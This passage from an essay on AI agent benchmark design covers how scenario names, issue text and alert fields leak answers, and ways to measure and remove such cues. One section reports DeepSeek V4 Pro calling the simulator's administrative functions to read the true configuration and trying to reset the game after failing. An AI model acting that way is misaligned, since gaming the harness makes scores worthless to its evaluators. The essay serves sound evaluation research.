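Published rankings are also uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first on CausalGame's *Leaderboard*, where it averages 88.7% on the Antenna Trap scenarios. In the paper's patched results, the same model scores 75.0% on those scenarios. Its Deployment Zone scores are nearly the same in both sources, at 62.8% on the leaderboard and 61.3% in the paper. A leaked name could produce this pattern, since "antenna_trap" is a more useful hint than the Deployment Zone name. Chance could also produce it, because each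 scenario had only three trials and the scores varied a lot. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether its runs came before or after the patch.

### Reading a field and searching for one

Chen and colleagues conclude from the leak that an agent that has the chance will look for a shortcut to the answer instead of doing the experiment. They call this "a property of the agent, not of our particular leak", and expect the problem to grow as agents gain more autonomy and more tools.

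Chen and colleagues' best evidence comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a mode with a command line, the model often explored the simulator's interface instead of the drones. It called administrative functions that returned the true configuration, and in some sessions it tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. But 14 of its 44 runs never finished, mostly because of such probing, and they left the failed runs out of the survival averages.

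The case against the other models is weaker. The name appeared in the output of a tool that an agent would naturally use to find out which settings were allowed. The instructions described the simulator as a black box whose rules the agent had to discover, mentioned that some environmental data was hidden, and encouraged the agent to query for it. An agent that notices an informative field and considers its meaning is roughly following those instructions. On this view, the test is at fault, as it was with the batch-7 alert.

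Stronger models may have higher leak rates because they look for shortcuts more often, or just because they read tool output more carefully. The agents weren't hiding the name, since they put it in their final reports. Shortcut-seeking is a fair description of DeepSeek V4 Pro's command-line sessions, but it is a guess for the 13 models in the main comparison because the paper doesn't report how many agents went looking for the name and how many simply received it.

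### Taking away the description of a vulnerability

Security researchers have deliberately varied how much information agents get, for a cleaner comparison. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested agents on 15 real software flaws that were already public. A GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description of the flaw and one (7%) when it didn't. The researchers concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

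This result is now historical. Within about a year, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported in *CyberGym* that agents had helped to uncover 34 previously unknown flaws. But the 2024 experiment still illustrates how much of a task can consist of discovery. It doesn't measure the effect of a self-labelling cue, because the description was a legitimate part of the job. A "one-day" flaw is public but not yet fixed everywhere, so both attackers and defenders can read about it. Without the description, the agent had to do a different and harder job.

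CyberGym itself contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent must produce an input that crashes the program as it was before the fix but not the repaired version. Wang and colleagues defined four levels of information, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unrepaired source code | An open search for flaws |
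| 1 | A short description of the flaw | Reproducing a flaw from a written report |
| 2 | A record of where the program crashed | Working from a report that includes the location |
| 3 | The fix and the repaired code | A fix that exists but is not yet widely installed |

With GPT-4.1, the agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1. It did much better again at levels 2 and 3. These scores are from 2025 and the model is now old, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

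Even the step from level 0 to level 1 changes two things, because the description added at level 1 both gives the agent information about the flaw and identifies which flaw will count. At level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but the success rate counts only inputs that stop crashing the program after one particular fix, so an agent that finds a different real flaw will usually fail. This matters in practice, since agents across the CyberGym experiments produced 759 inputs that still crashed the repaired program.

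The description also includes information from developers who had already fixed the flaw, whereas a user who reports a crash often knows only that the program crashed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the description by rephrasing the message that the developers attached to their fix. They dropped cases in which that message gave too little detail about the flaw, such as its approximate location and root cause. In one of the paper's examples, the description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the crash, and the agent begins by searching the code for those words.

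*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) nevertheless calls level 1 the most realistic of the four and treats levels 2 and 3 as leaking parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues defend the higher levels as realistic, citing a survey in which the exact location of the flaw was considered necessary for a complete report and noting that attackers routinely study released fixes. The disagreement is about what the score should mean. Giving the location is fair if the score is meant to show that an agent can turn a full report into a working test, but even the level 1 description gives away too much if the score is meant to show that the agent can find flaws.

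Later benchmarks have kept the graded levels or made finding the flaw part of the task again. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has a lowest level that gives the agent only a web application's address, and the next level adds the vulnerable pages. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects, and the agent has to find, reproduce and then repair each one.

How much a hint helps also depends on the agent. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and eight open models failed on every vulnerability even with the description, so the hint did not raise their scores. An agent good enough to find every flaw alone would gain nothing either. Agents in between should gain the most, because they can use the answer but can't yet find it. A cue that barely changed the scores of last year's models may therefore matter a lot for this year's, and a gap measured with GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 may not hold for other models.

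### Solutions in SWE-bench issues

Unlike the security benchmarks, where the designers chose what to reveal, SWE-bench reveals some answers because they were already in its source material. The agent gets a code repository and the text of a real GitHub issue, which is a problem report, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. People wrote those issues to get software fixed, so the discussion sometimes includes the fix.

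*SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the apparent successes of SWE-Agent with GPT-4. According to a summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 32.67% of them involved a leaked solution and 31.08% passed only because the tests were weak. Removing the suspect cases lowered the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

Leaked solutions explain only about half of that fall. Removing only the leaked successes would leave a rate of about 8.4%. Even that figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the agent would have failed all of those tasks without the leaked text, and some of the fixes may have been easy enough to find anyway. Checking this would mean deleting the solution from the issue and running the task again, rather than dropping the task from the count.

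The same problem affects the figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers had checked by hand. *SWE-Bench+* found 37 tasks in Verified, and 18 in the smaller SWE-bench Lite, where the issue or its discussion contained the solution. Its corrections cut the agent's score on Verified from 22.4% (112 tasks) to 10.0% (50 tasks). Leaked solutions can account for at most 37 of the 62 lost successes, and the rest were removed because of weak tests or incorrect fixes. Removing only the leaks would have left a score of at least 15%.

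*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) credits the manual checking behind Verified with addressing leaked solutions and weak tests. The 37 cases suggest that the checking missed many leaks. They would be easy to miss, since a reviewer who asks whether an issue is clear enough to solve has no reason to object to one that spells out the solution.

Later audits have mostly looked for other faults. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined training contamination, not the text of the issues. It recalculated the scores of the ten leading systems on Verified without the tasks it judged contaminated. Scores fell by up to 11.8% overall and by more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours of work.

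OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that it had earlier recommended. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation. It sorts the problems mainly into four types:

- tests that insist on details the prompt never mentioned
- prompts that leave out requirements
- tests that check too little
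- prompts that mislead

In one misleading prompt, the examples had a single space at the start of a line, while the hidden test demanded two.

None of the four types is a prompt that states the solution. SWE-Bench Pro can still leak answers, since Shao and colleagues caught an agent following an identifier in that benchmark to the public fix. But the four types show that issue text can also contain too little information. Someone who trims an issue to remove a hint may also remove a requirement that the tests enforce, and the agent will then fail for a reason unrelated to its skill.

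*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that keeping explicit issue discussions in a benchmark may be valid if the agent will work with equally explicit discussions in practice. A programmer who takes over an issue would read a maintainer's comment explaining the decisive condition. But the same comment changes the task if the benchmark is meant to show that an agent can infer a fix from an ordinary bug report. A link to the finished fix is harder to defend, because an agent that has the link can simply use the fix.

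### What each comparison takes away

To isolate the effect of a label, an experiment has to remove only the words a real worker would not have, and compare the same tasks with and without them. None of these studies clearly does both.

| Comparison | What the agent loses | Would a real worker have it? | Same tasks compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGame before and after the patch | The scenario's name, and access to configuration data | No | Unclear, because agents' reports determined which trials counted as leaked |
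| The 2024 vulnerability study | The public description | Yes, once the flaw is public | Yes |
| CyberGym, level 1 against level 0 | A description based on the fix | In part, though a first report may not give the cause | Yes, but the agent also loses its target |
| CyberGym, level 3 against level 2 | The fix and the repaired code | Only after the fix is released | Yes |
| *SWE-Bench+* corrections | Nothing, since the study discounts successes afterwards | Sometimes | No rerun without the leaked text |

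CausalGame comes closest to isolating a label, because no engineer would find the word "trap" in a list of permitted drone settings. The security experiments have better controls, but they remove evidence along with any hindsight it contains, so the fall from 87% to 7% doesn't show how much a "false alarm" label affects scores. Withholding a vulnerability description is like deleting the whole batch-7 alert, including which machine was busy, rather than just the words "false alarm, scheduled job".

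## Measuring how much a cue gives away

Benchmark authors know the right answer to every scenario, so they can count how often a suspicious phrase appears with each answer. In a constructed set of 100 alerts, for example, 30 are real incidents and 70 are harmless. The phrase "known false alarm" appears on 63 of the harmless alerts and none of the real ones.

| | With the phrase | Without it | Total |
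|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Real | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A rule that answers "harmless" when the phrase appears and "real" otherwise gets 63 + 30 = 93 alerts right. Always answering "harmless" would get 70 right, so the phrase raises accuracy by 23 points.

### The same phrase in bits

Accuracy can miss a cue that shifts the odds without changing the best guess. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, picks up such shifts. For a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability p, it is

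H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Before an agent reads anything, the chance that an alert is real is 30%, so the uncertainty is

H(0.30) = 0.30 × 1.737 + 0.70 × 0.515 ≈ 0.88 bits

All 63 alerts with the phrase are harmless, so no uncertainty remains about them. Of the 37 without it, 30 are real, and H(30/37) is about 0.70 bits. On average, the uncertainty left after checking for the phrase is

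0.63 × 0 + 0.37 × 0.70 ≈ 0.26 bits

The phrase therefore removes 0.88 − 0.26 = 0.62 bits, about 70% of what there was to find out.

The result depends on where the phrase appears, and not on its wording:

| Harmless alerts with the phrase (of 70) | Real alerts with it (of 30) | Best score from the phrase alone | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 93% | 0.62 bits |
| 14 | 6 | 70% | 0 bits |
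| 35 | 3 | 70% | 0.12 bits |

If the phrase "known false alarm" appears on 14 harmless and 6 real alerts, it appears on a fifth of each kind. An alert with the phrase then has a 14/20, or 70%, chance of being harmless, the same as any other alert, so the phrase is useless as a clue.

In the version where the phrase appears in 35 harmless alerts and 3 real ones, 92% of the alerts with the phrase are harmless. The 62 alerts without it are 35 harmless and 27 real, so "harmless" is the best guess either way. Guessing from the phrase alone therefore scores 70%, the same as ignoring it, and an author who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the phrase gave nothing away. An agent could use the phrase to close 38 alerts unopened and investigate only the other 62. If its investigations were perfect, it would score 97% and miss three real incidents. Whether that is a fair test depends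 on how often such notes are wrong in real work.

### From a leak to an inflated score

A leak rarely affects every scenario. Suppose a share q of the scenarios contains one, and the agent succeeds at rate a on those and at rate d on the rest. Its overall score is

S = qa + (1 − q)d

With q = 0.4, a = 0.95 and d = 0.5, the score is 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68. If the leaked scenarios are otherwise as hard as the rest, the agent would have scored 0.5 without the leak, so the leak inflates the score by q(a − d), or 18 percentage points.

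A leak also narrows the gap between agents' scores. A better agent with d = 0.6 and the same a would score 0.74, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.

An author who knows S, q and a can solve for d, but the estimate is sensitive to q. A score of 0.68 with a = 0.95 implies d = 0.56 if 30% of scenarios leak and d = 0.41 if half of them do. The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful, because cues tend to appear in particular kinds of scenario, such as false alarms. A rerun without the leak avoids both problems but costs money, so it makes sense to start with tests that need only the text.

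### Taking the tools away

A text-only baseline is the easiest of these to run. The tester gives a model everything the agent would see before its first tool call, removes the tools and asks for a verdict. If the text gives nothing away, the model's score over many scenarios should be close to the score from always giving the most common answer.

The test became well known through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Given "A man is asleep on a bench" and "A man is awake", the right answer is contradiction. The hypothesis alone shouldn't give away the answer, since "A man is awake" contradicts some premises and follows from others. But in 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues found that classifiers shown only the hypothesis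 did far better than always guessing the most common answer. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) explain in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that people had often written the hypotheses by making trivial changes to the premise, which left patterns in the wording. Before 2018, designers of visual question answering tests had already reported scores for models given the question without the image, according to Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

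Accuracy alone may not distinguish a useful agent from one that gives the same answer every time. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABENCH, which includes a set of 35 network alerts, 30 of them false alarms. With full access to tools, DeepSeek-Reasoner classified 85.7% of the alerts correctly and caught four of the five attacks. An agent that called every alert a false alarm would also score 85.7% (30 of 35) but catch no attacks. A text-only score should therefore be compared with the score from a constant answer, and results for real and harmless cases should be reported separately.

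A high text-only score doesn't prove there is a self-labelling cue. The opening text is supposed to contain symptoms, and some are strong evidence for the right answer. The model may also know the answer already. On MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions about images, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without seeing any image, mostly because of what it had learned in training.

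A low score doesn't rule out giveaway cues either. The test doesn't cover anything the agent finds later, such as the finished job called "expire-cert" in the certificate scenario. A model that sees one scenario at a time also can't detect a pattern across the whole set. If only injected log lines have milliseconds in their timestamps, a model would have to see many solved cases to learn that milliseconds mark an injected line.

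### Training a classifier on the scenarios

A classifier can find such regularities because it is trained on solved cases. The tester divides the scenarios into, say, five groups, trains a simple model on the text and answers of four, and has it predict the answers for the fifth. The tester repeats this for each group, so every scenario gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The model can be as basic as a word counter. On the 100 alerts, it would soon learn that "known false alarm" predicts the answer, and would score about 93%.

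Brown and colleagues applied this procedure to visual benchmarks, using a small language model, Qwen2-7B, that saw only the text. In the ordinary text-only test, two of the benchmarks seemed to give away equally little. The model gave the right option an average probability of 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the image. After training on the other groups, the average rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench builds its questions from templates, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another template-based set, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involved them.

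This test may overstate how much a cue helps an agent, because the classifier learns from the answer key, which an agent never sees. A high score shows that a pattern exists, not that any agent exploits it. But an agent could learn the pattern if its developer trains it on similar tasks from the same generator. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that applied VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the apparent progress was possible without the video.

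Near-copies of a scenario are the main technical problem. If ten variants of the certificate scenario appear across all five groups, the classifier can learn the answer from some variants and repeat it for the others. All variants of a scenario should go into the same group. Small benchmarks also make the accuracy estimate imprecise. With 40 scenarios and a true accuracy of 70%, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so only a blatant cue would be detectable.

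Brown and colleagues also compared removing suspicious questions with removing the same number at random, a control worth copying. Hand-written filters based on answer statistics removed 54% of VSI-Bench. This widened the gap between the trained video model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions moved another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removals produced. The classifier had found little to learn in MMMU, and removing the questions it picked was apparently no better than removing random ones.

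### Usable information

The 0.62 bits in the alert example came from counting a phrase that somebody already suspected of giving away the answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues show how to estimate the same quantity for a whole text, without choosing a phrase first. They build on a measure called V-usable information, where V is a family of models, such as all the versions of a language model that further training could produce.

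The family matters because information can be present without a given model being able to use it. Encrypting an alert changes how much a given model can get out of it, but not how much information it contains in Shannon's classical sense, since somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Similarly, a language model can use Juliet's function names, but a conventional code analyser can't.

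To estimate the measure, the tester trains two models from the same family. One sees the scenario text X and learns to predict the answer Y. The other sees an empty string, so it can learn only how common each answer is. On fresh scenarios, the tester records the probability that each model gives to the correct answer and computes

I(X → Y) = average of [log₂ p(correct answer, with text) − log₂ p(correct answer, without text)]

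The term inside the brackets is a score for a single scenario. In the 100-alert example, it has three possible values for a model that reads only the phrase and has learned the frequencies perfectly:

| Alert | Probability without text | Probability with text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with the phrase (63) | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.51 bits |
| Real, without it (30) | 0.30 | 0.81 | +1.43 bits |
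| Harmless, without it (7) | 0.70 | 0.19 | −1.89 bits |

The average over all 100 is 0.62 bits, as before, but the individual scores also show which scenarios the text gives away and which it makes harder. The seven unlabelled harmless alerts have negative scores because the missing phrase makes them look real.

For SNLI, a language inference dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that both sentences together gave the model BERT between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of information on average, depending on the answer. The hypothesis alone gave it 0.55 to 0.59 bits, about half as much, and the premise alone gave it almost none.

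They also describe two refinements useful for finding cues. The first is to delete a single word from the text, without retraining the model, and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes, which points to the words responsible. The second is to measure how much a feature adds to what another feature already provides. In a hate speech dataset, 50 offensive words provided 0.490 bits, and still provided 0.482 bits when the model already had the sentiment (positive or negative). For alerts, the tester could measure how many bits "known false alarm" adds for a model that already has the machine's name and the CPU reading. This helps separate giveaways from legitimate symptoms, but somebody still has to decide which features are legitimate.

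The method needs a lot of data, and the training scenarios and the fresh ones must come from the same distribution. Overtraining also distorts it more than it distorts accuracy, because confident errors on a few scenarios greatly reduce the score in bits but only slightly reduce accuracy. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, such as "real or harmless"; Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open-ended text, such as a written account of a root cause, to future work. Most agent benchmarks have at most a few hundred scenarios, so a plain classifier is the more realistic choice for many of them.

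### Running the agent again

The text tests don't involve an agent with tools, so they can't measure how much a cue changes an agent's score. In a masked rerun, the tester replaces the suspected cue with neutral text and runs the same agent on the same scenario, with everything else unchanged. For example, "CPU high on batch-7, false alarm, scheduled job" becomes "CPU high on batch-7". Agents vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs, and no run should be excluded because of what the agent writes in its report. Chen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison in CausalGame did not meet this last requirement.

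Because the scenarios are the same, the tester can focus on those whose outcome changes. Suppose masking turns 12 of 50 scenarios from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, so the score falls by 20 points. If masking made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Masking can go wrong in several ways:

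- The replacement removes evidence as well as the verdict, so the task becomes harder than the real job.
- The replacement is itself a label. If only harmless alerts contain "[removed]", the agent has the same cue in a new form.
- A second cue carries the same answer. The score then barely moves, and the tester wrongly clears the first one.

Jajodia and colleagues give a small example comparing a question's original wording with a more neutral version. They built SIABENCH's 25 in-depth investigations from public training exercises, replaced file names like "steal.pcap" with neutral ones like "capture.pcap", and rewrote questions that assumed part of the answer. One original question asked for the address responsible for "the port scan activity". The new version first asks whether there is any evidence of port scanning. GPT-4o-mini got the original wrong after picking an address from a summary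 of the traffic, but got the new version right after examining connections port by port.

In the other example, the original question asked for the address of the PHP file that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the memory image for ".php" and found it. When the question mentioned only "a file", the model searched for programs and archives instead and found only system files.

These are single examples without overall scores, so they can't show how much the original wording helped agents across the benchmark. The rewording also removes only part of the hint. A question about evidence of port scanning still suggests port scanning to the agent, and "yes" is a safe guess because all 25 investigations involve real attacks.

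A swapped-label rerun goes further and changes the cue to point to the wrong answer, while the evidence stays the same. The batch-7 alert might read "confirmed outage, act now" although the nightly job is running normally. Published examples for agent benchmarks seem to be rare, but constructed numbers show why the test is useful:

| What the agent does with a label | Score with true label | Score with neutral text | Score with false label |
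|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Treats it as a hypothesis and checks it | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores it | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rerunning the test with the label masked lowers the score by the same 45 points for an agent that copies the label and an agent that checks it. Only a false label distinguishes them, because the checking agent rejects it and scores as it would have with no label.

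The evidence in the scenario has to be strong enough to overrule the label. Otherwise, following the label is reasonable, and the test penalises agents for good judgement. The correct answer must also stay the same when the label is swapped. If the label was the only sign that a job was routine, changing it leaves the scenario without a correct answer. True and false labels should be mixed, because if every label is false, an agent can learn to do the opposite of what it reads.

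### ALERT-BENCH and the two-line rule

ALERT-BENCH shows how these tests can give conflicting results on a real benchmark. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) present it in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (SOC stands for security operations centre). They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through Wazuh, a system that collects security logs and raises alerts. They labelled an alert as an attack if it matched an event that the makers of the recordings had marked as an attack, and as harmless otherwise. The agent starts with a single alert, can search the surrounding logs and other alerts, and must then dismiss the alert or escalate it to a human analyst. The agent's tools can't access the labels.

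The main test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to attacks. Each alert comes from a detection rule, and the published breakdown by rule is enough to compute the score of a simple lookup that gives the most common answer for each rule and ignores everything else.

| Detection rule | Attack | Harmless | Lookup's answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 | Dismiss | 0 |
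| Generic intrusion detection event | 0 | 275 | Dismiss | 0 |
| Encrypted connection set up (TLS) | 3 | 273 | Dismiss | 3 |
| Web server 400 error | 187 | 0 | Escalate | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 | Escalate | 0 |
| Virus database update | 0 | 25 | Dismiss | 0 |
| 14 other rules together | 2 | 16 | Dismiss | 2 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | | 5 |

The mail logins and the generic events account for 708 alerts, 57% of the total, none of them attacks. The lookup classifies 1,242 of the 1,247 alerts correctly (99.6%), with an F1 score of 0.989. It could do slightly better if the table separated the 14 small rules. In practice, the lookup just escalates web server 400 errors and dismisses everything else.

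The agents did far worse. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1. The simplest, which made at most three tool calls and did not review its verdicts, did best, with an F1 score of 0.744, but it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four used more computation but scored between 0.371 and 0.625. Two of them reviewed their own verdicts and became less accurate as a result. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

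Writing the two-line rule requires the answers, so the agents can't fairly be faulted for not finding it. An agent gets one alert, no feedback and no table. A 400 error means that a web server received a request it couldn't process, and on a real server faulty software and harmless crawlers cause such errors all the time. A successful login may come from an intruder with a stolen password. An agent can't tell from the rule names that in this recording every 400 error belongs to an attack and every login is innocent. That is a fact about the simulation, like the mail greetings in the DARPA data.

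Part of the pattern is visible without the table, though. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked a published set of alerts from the same simulated scenario by severity, a number that the writer of each detection rule assigns in advance and that an analyst can normally see. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.99 for the Wazuh alerts and 0.81 for the network alerts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

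Real alerts have a severity rating and analysts should use it, so it is not a self-labelling cue. But it is unusually informative here. Across the eight datasets in the study, severity had an average AUROC of 0.72, and on two of them it was no better than chance. An agent that sees one alert at a time also has to guess which severity threshold to use. Uetz and colleagues recommend comparing computationally demanding methods, including language models, with simple rankings like this one. Tsegai and colleagues left out trained classifiers because these need labelled examples from the same network. That is a fair reason not to include them as competitors, but researchers can still use them to examine the benchmark.

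They report no text-only baseline either, but the nearest substitute suggests that one would have missed how predictable the set is. When none of its searches returned any records, an agent had little beyond the alert itself, and four of the five designs then dismissed at least 88% of the attacks. The comparison is imperfect, because agents may have taken the empty results as a sign that all was well. Still, GPT-4.1 apparently couldn't recognise most of these attacks from the alert alone, while a lookup with access to the answers would identify nearly all of them.

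The paper's main result comes from AIDA, a new system Tsegai and colleagues built in which one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. AIDA had an F1 score of 0.958 and missed 3.1% of the attacks, which is much better than the other designs but slightly worse than the lookup. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone scored 0.917 and the full system 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from the investigator's instructions. These include a warning that for scanning alerts the alert's own content may be the only signal, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two kinds of web scanning. The team had used 170 other alerts from the same scenario to help settle the instructions.

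Using the same instructions, AIDA also did well on a second scenario, with an F1 score of 0.927 on 337 alerts, so it hasn't merely learned the quirks of the first. But both scenarios come from the same family of simulations, and all 124 successful mail logins in the second were harmless too. Building the lookup on one scenario and applying it to the other would show how much of the pattern they share.

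Tsegai and colleagues also searched for attack alerts that were identical to a harmless log line except for the timestamp and process number. They found three among the 225, and AIDA missed all three.

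## Removing the cues without damaging the task

Deleting "false alarm" from the batch-7 alert takes a second, but the same answer may remain in a job name or a tool reply. Careless deletion can also remove evidence that a real engineer would have had. A safer repair goes in this order:

1. List everything the agent can read.
2. Separate the observations from the verdicts.
3. Rewrite each verdict as the observation behind it.
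4. Replace names that give away the answer with neutral ones.
5. Keep grading data outside the environment.
6. Hide the fault injector and its traces.
7. Test the scenario again.

The order matters, because an author who starts by renaming files will miss names that appear only in tool output.

### Listing and sorting

The list of places to check has to cover the opening message, the tool descriptions, every reply a tool can return, file names, job lists, environment variables and version history. In CausalGame, the leaked name was in a routine reply about permitted settings, so checking only the instructions would have missed it.

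A benchmark author can list every reply an agent could see if the replies are fixed in advance. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, the builders ran twelve diagnostic tools on each verified fault, covering the objects, services, nodes and source files that belong to the case, and stored the output. When the agent makes one of the same queries, it gets the stored reply instead of querying a live cluster. A case has an average of 599 stored replies for the smaller test application and 1,708 for the larger. The builders scanned them all to find which ones support each step of a diagnosis, and an author could scan the same store for replies that give the diagnosis away. For a live system, the nearest substitute is to save every reply from several trial runs and search those.

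As a working definition, an observation is something a sensor, program or colleague could have recorded at the time without knowing the answer, while a verdict requires the answer. In the certificate scenario, the release note "Routine release, no effect on payments" mixes the two. It could become "new delivery-date filter, smaller images on result pages". The chat message "payments broke right when the cert ran out" could become "card payments failing since about 14:00, anyone else?" The expiry time stays in the certificate, where an engineer would look for it.

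*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for alerts. The benchmark puts an agent in charge of a running web application while dozens of faults come and go. All the alerts come from 44 rules, each a condition that a monitoring program can compute, such as a service's 95th-percentile latency staying above 3,000 milliseconds for a minute. One rule fires when a container restarts after exceeding its memory limit. Its text can stay even though it looks like a diagnosis, because a monitoring system can detect this without any investigation and the agent still has to find out why the memory filled up.

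Alerts written this way can still be very informative. Tian and colleagues included a baseline with no language model. It takes the affected service from the alert's labels and looks up the alert's name in a fixed table to get a suspected cause and a repair. This baseline located 36.4% of the faults, and only two of the 18 combinations of method and language model did better. The models were fairly cheap, on a budget of under $8 a run. Such tables are a legitimate clue, like severity ratings, but agents should have to beat them to get credit for investigating.

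### The three alerts, rewritten

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Error rate above 5% on checkout-api | Error rate on checkout-api above 5% for 5 minutes, now 7% |
| Disk 91% full on orders-db | Disk use on orders-db above 90% for 5 minutes, now 91% |
| CPU high on batch-7, false alarm, scheduled job | CPU use on batch-7 above 90% for 5 minutes, now 96% |

Only the third alert contained a verdict, but all three change to follow a single template. If only the label were removed, "CPU high on batch-7" would be the only alert without a number. If harmless alerts throughout the benchmark were vague in this way, an agent trained on similar tasks could learn to dismiss vague alerts.

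The words "scheduled job" were also true, so the environment still needs to contain that information. The author adds the nightly report to the job schedule, with its start time and usual duration, and makes sure the CPU history shows the same climb on earlier nights. Other machines need entries in the schedule too, or it would single out batch-7. A comment in the schedule such as "always sets off the CPU alert, ignore" would give away the answer again.

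Every word of the new alert would also be true in the twin scenario with the runaway process.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) hides attacks in a company's simulated records and starts the agent with only a short alert, which contains about as little text as an analyst could use. In the published example, an email filter has flagged suspicious inbound mail to a named employee at a given time because a message matched "heuristic detection rules". The agent must investigate the full scope, identify indicators of compromise (traces such as an attacker's addresses and domains) and determine the impact. The only indicator in the alert is the employee's own email address, so the agent has to find the sender, the subject line and the attacker's method itself.

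Some hints remain even here. The name of the product that raised the alert narrows down the type of attack, and Amouyal and colleagues use it in a scripted baseline that picks one of four fixed playbooks based on the alert's source. This hint is legitimate because real alerts also have a source. The language-model agents clearly outperformed the playbooks.

The request to identify indicators of compromise is more questionable because it presupposes a compromise. That assumption is always right in LEGION, where all 74 scenario templates are attacks. This is acceptable in a test of how fully an agent can reconstruct an attack. To test whether an agent can tell if an attack happened at all, the alert would need a more open request, such as "find out what happened and whether it needs action".

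Tools can also reveal the answer. Amouyal and colleagues tried removing the tools with built-in detection logic, such as one that lists risky users. They also limited the threat-intelligence tool's replies to "malicious" or "benign", leaving out the attacks in which an address had taken part. The share of attack events found by one agent design fell from 91% to 88%, and to 84% when it had only database queries and threat intelligence. These agents apparently didn't need the extra help much, although they could still look up whether an address was malicious.

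### Which names to keep

The main objection to stripping names and descriptions is that they have legitimate uses. An engineer can guess from the name payments-gateway where card payments go. If the benchmark's author renames the service svc-03, the agent has to work out a system layout that every employee already knows. A low score might then mean only that the agent couldn't tell which service was which.

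Experiments with renamed code suggest that removing cues from names also makes the task harder. *When Names Disappear* (2025) cites earlier work in which renaming identifiers, the names of functions and variables, substantially reduced performance. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) replaced one identifier at a time and asked models to summarise the code. Replacing a function's name hurt the summaries most, followed by parameters and then local variables. Function names appeared only 1.11 times per snippet on average, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. More likely, function names matter because they often sum up what the code does. The most useful names are therefore also the most likely to contain the answer, as in Juliet.

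The choice of replacement names also affects the results. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents on renamed code and found insecure outcomes in 11.8% of runs with random names and 6.6% of runs with neutral names.

Misleading names may be worse than random ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which shuffled or misleading variable names harmed code analysis more than random strings did. It also found that a model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), plausible but wrong names also led fast readers to make errors, while plain renaming in Python sometimes gave better results than the original code. Replacing a telling name with a false one therefore changes what the benchmark tests, because the false name can mislead the agent.

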